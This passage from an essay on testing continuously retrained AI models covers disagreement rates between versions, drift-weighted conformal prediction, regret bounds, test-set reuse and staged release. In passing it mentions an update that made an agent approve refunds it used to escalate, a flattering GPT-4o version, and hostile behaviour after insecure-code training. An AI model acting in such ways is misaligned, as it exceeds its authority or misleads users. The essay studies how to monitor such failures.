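where *g*ₜ(*x*) is what version *t* does with request *x*, such as answering, declining to answer, passing the case to a person or authorising an action. This would reveal that an update had made a customer service agent start approving refunds it used to pass to staff. But if the medical assistant recommends one tablet before the update and ten after it, both outcomes count as "answer" and *D* doesn't change. Abbas and colleagues acknowledge this blind spot and recommend scoring the content of answers as well. They also treat a nonzero *D* as a reason to inspect the changed requests, since some of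 the changes may be improvements. Their paper proposes the statistic but doesn't test it on a deployed system.

A comparison also covers only the settings the company tests. Kaplan's retrained Qwen model gave almost the same answers as before with reasoning on, but much worse answers with reasoning off.

Major updates tend to change too many answers for the bound to be useful. In the five updates within a model family that Sheng and Lu studied, the new model failed 25% to 29% of the MMLU-Pro questions that the old one had answered correctly. On school maths problems, the figure ranged from 2.6% to 23.6%. *MUSCLE* (2024) reports rates of more than 60% in the worst cases, and finds more of these changes when the overall improvement is small. A few hours of retraining would presumably change much less, but Cursor hasn't published a disagreement rate for its updates.

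Among MMLU-Pro questions that the old model had answered correctly, the new model's confidence was a good guide to which answers had become wrong and needed checking. When Sheng and Lu compared a question that the new model got wrong with one that it still got right, the model was less confident in its wrong answer 82% to 85% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. But a company without an answer key doesn't know which questions the old model got right. On the full set of questions, the figure fell to between 59% and 63%.

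### Giving old evidence less weight

The disagreement rate is little help for a model that predicts numbers, because retraining usually changes nearly every prediction slightly, though the sizes of the model's errors may hardly change. Conformal prediction uses past errors to put a margin around each new prediction. In the simplest version, a developer measures the model's errors on cases it wasn't trained on and chooses a margin wide enough to cover slightly more than 90% of them. The true value for the next case will then fall within the margin at least 90% of the time if the cases are exchangeable, meaning their order carries no information.

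Drift breaks that condition. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, therefore give each past case *i* a weight *w*ᵢ between 0 and 1, usually lower for older cases, and choose the margin from the weighted errors. If the cases are independent, coverage falls short of 90% by at most

2 × (sum of *w*ᵢ*d*ᵢ) ÷ (1 + sum of *w*ᵢ)

Here *d*ᵢ measures how much the conditions that produced case *i* differ from those that will produce the next one. It is the most that any event's probability differs between the two, so it runs from 0 for identical conditions to 1 for completely different ones. Old cases do little harm if they have low weights.

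A simple scheme multiplies each case's weight by 0.99 whenever a new case arrives. If conditions change gradually, with *d* growing by at most 0.0001 per case, coverage falls short by at most 2 percentage points. After a sudden change, the limit on the shortfall is 0.99*ᵏ*, where *k* is the number of cases since the change. This is about 37 points after 100 cases and 5 points after 300.

Barber and colleagues tested the weights on Australian electricity data from 1996 to 1999, where the model predicted how much power moved between two states. Without weights, margins meant to cover 90% of the true values covered 85.2%. When they shuffled the data, coverage was 89.9%, so the shortfall came from changes over time. With weights, coverage on the original data was 89.0%, but the margins were about 7% wider. Fitting the model itself mainly to recent data gave 89.3% coverage with narrower margins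 than the unweighted method. Updating a model can therefore make its predictions more accurate, even though it makes old evidence less relevant.

Weighting also discards information. By the usual formula, a long record with these weights has an effective sample size of only about 200 equally weighted cases. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) warns that actual coverage becomes more variable as the effective sample size shrinks.

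The bound holds whatever causes the errors to change, so a developer could apply it to a record made by several versions of a model. Each update would count as a possible sudden change. If people can check only 50 cases between updates, the worst-case shortfall just before the next update is still about 61 points. To get a useful guarantee, the developer would have to show that the updates change the errors only slightly. Even then, 90% is an average over cases and does not apply to any particular one. Barber and colleagues add that, without further assumptions, no method can guarantee coverage for a new case that does not resemble the earlier ones.

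### Can we predict the learning process instead?

A defender of continuous learning could reply that we should judge the training procedure, since it stays the same while the weights change. An engineer who knows that the procedure reliably produces good models might not need to test each one.

Tests of an earlier version are a better guide to a later version's average behavior than to its individual answers. *Predictive Churn with the Set of Good Models* (Watson-Daniels, du Pin Calmon and colleagues, 2024) studies groups of models that perform almost as well as the best one available. Such models can give conflicting predictions for the same person, and an update may replace one with another. If one model approves an applicant and another rejects them, knowing that the next model will be nearly optimal doesn't tell the applicant what to expect. But the paper also shows how a developer can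 use the amount of conflict among these models to estimate how many predictions an update is likely to change, even without knowing which ones.

Past updates, such as OpenAI's updates to GPT-4o before April 2025, can give a training procedure a track record, but each update counts as only one trial. After 33 updates in a row without a serious fault, the chance of one in each update could still be as high as 8.7%, at 95% confidence. Testing thousands more answers from those 33 versions would make faults easier to find but wouldn't increase the number of trials. The track record also applies to later updates only if the procedure stays the same.

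Some guarantees in the theory of online learning hold even if the future doesn't resemble the past. They limit regret, which *Introduction to Online Convex Optimization* (2019) defines as the learner's total loss minus the total loss of the best fixed decision in hindsight. Average regret is regret divided by the number of rounds, *T*. *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* (2018) proves a limit for a method that raises or lowers the weight of each option according to its past results, much as Feng's method does with approval strategies. With *n* options, the expected average regret is at most a constant times √(ln *n* / *T*), even if an opponent chooses the rewards, so quadrupling the number of rounds halves the limit.

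A low-regret guarantee is about average performance over time, so it allows many wrong answers. A system that answers a daily question wrongly for 30 days and correctly for the rest of the year is wrong only about 8% of the time, but anyone who relied on it during those 30 days got a wrong answer. If a question comes up once in 10,000 requests, the system can get it wrong every time and add only 0.01 percentage points to its failure rate. Low regret also doesn't guarantee good average performance, because regret is measured against the best fixed decision. If that decision fails 30% of the time, a system with almost no regret may fail nearly as often.

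The proofs also require a suitable set of decisions, such as a short list of options or a convex set with a convex loss. Training a large neural network generally doesn't meet the convexity condition, so these guarantees don't apply directly to a chat model's answers.

### People change too

A model's past test results may still be useful after the model changes. Hospitals judge surgeons by their past operations, even though surgeons learn, age and forget.

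The comparison does show that a track record can remain useful after some change, but how much change depends on how precise a conclusion we want to draw. If a model passes 95% of its tests and an update changes 1% of its answers, it will still pass at least 94%, which may be enough to call it competent. But if the tests had shown that the model fails at most 0.1% of the time, the same update would raise that limit to 1.1%. With people, we often ask only whether they are competent, and we seldom have enough evidence to claim that someone fails less than once in a thousand cases.

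We know from long experience with people that a surgeon who takes an accounting course is unlikely to operate differently afterwards, and that a stroke or a long absence is a reason to check a surgeon's skills again. Developers have much less experience of how models change, and some of it is discouraging. For example, training a model to write insecure code made it give hostile answers to unrelated questions. A model update can also reach every user within hours, whereas a surgeon's decline affects only that surgeon's patients.

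Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin (2026), in *Machine Psychometrics*, propose adapting methods from human psychological testing. Each version of a model would have a profile of traits, such as how well its confidence matches its accuracy and how easily users can sway it, and the developer would keep checking for drift. A profile could be more informative than a single score, because two models with the same accuracy may respond very differently to a user who is confident but wrong. But a profile of one version helps predict the next only if the traits carry over, which still needs to be tested. Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin also note that tests of both people and models lose value when training targets the test.

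It is easier to test how a model has changed than how a surgeon has, because a company can keep an exact copy of last year's model and give it and the current one the same 3,000 questions overnight.

### What developers can recover

The company could keep the tested version in service, which would preserve the 0.1% limit as long as the questions and right answers stayed the same, but the model wouldn't improve and its knowledge would go out of date. As a compromise, Abbas and colleagues suggest storing recent facts and preferences outside the model, where people can correct or delete them, and changing the weights less often. This reduces the number of updates whose disagreement rates add up, but the stored notes can also change the system's behaviour.

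A developer can check each new version with the same set of test questions. Most of the effort goes into labels, the right answers that people supply. Renggli and colleagues calculated how many labels are enough to compare 32 new versions with their predecessors, measuring each difference in accuracy to within one percentage point with 99.99% reliability.

| Limit on changed predictions | Developers don't see the results | Developers see each pass or fail |
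|---|---|---|
| None | 267,385 labels | 641,684 labels |
| At most 10% | About 29,000 | About 67,000 |

Testing requires a larger test set when developers see the results, because they can use each pass or fail to adjust the next version to the test. After 32 results there are 2³² possible histories, and the test has to be reliable for all of them. When the set has been used for the planned number of tests, the software raises an alarm to signal that a new set is needed. With one test every five hours, a set planned for 32 tests would need replacing in less than a week.

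A developer can spread out the work by labelling only the questions on which the two versions disagree, since the others can't affect the difference in accuracy. If at most 10% of the predictions change, this takes 2,188 labels per version. At five seconds per label, that is about three hours of work per version, or nearly 15 hours a day if there is a new version every five hours. Checking a long medical answer or a piece of code would take far longer than five seconds.

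A standing test set also goes out of date. *Not Your Grandfathers Test Set* (2020) explains that once incoming data no longer resemble the test set, the results no longer indicate how a model performs in use. Regularly replacing the test examples solves this but requires new labels, so the paper proposes estimating accuracy partly from recent unlabelled data. Abbas and colleagues recommend testing every update on both a standing set and a fresh one. Comparing each new version with the original as well as the previous one also helps avoid bio-creep, the build-up of small declines over successive updates that can affect medical software.

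Staged release tests a version on real requests by giving it to a small group of users first. If the version fails on one request in 10,000, a group that makes 30,000 requests has a 95% chance of meeting at least one failure. A popular product can reach that number quickly. At Cursor Tab's 2025 traffic, 0.1% of requests would be about 83,000 in five hours. However, the first users bear the risk. The method fails when nobody recognises the fault or when users like it, as in OpenAI's tests of the flattering version of GPT-4o. A five-hour trial would also miss harm that takes weeks to appear.

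Testing a system repeatedly after release can catch unannounced changes, as Vasilyev's twice-daily questions did. This takes enough repeated requests to separate real changes from noise, and it finds a fault only after users have been exposed to it. If a company releases four or five versions a day, one daily test will miss most of them.

When a system causes harm, investigators need the version that caused it. They can rerun it only if the company has saved the user's input, any stored notes and retrieved pages, the weights, and the code and settings. Saving a full copy of a model the size of Composer 2 every five hours for a week would take about 33 terabytes, though saving only the changes could take far less. The logs would also contain private conversations, so keeping them longer would increase the harm from a leak and could conflict with users' requests to delete their data.

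With these records, investigators could repeat the request to see how often the version gives the harmful answer, then remove a stored note or a retrieved page to see whether it caused the answer. But an answer that the version gives once in 1,000 attempts on average has a 37% chance of not appearing in 1,000 reruns.
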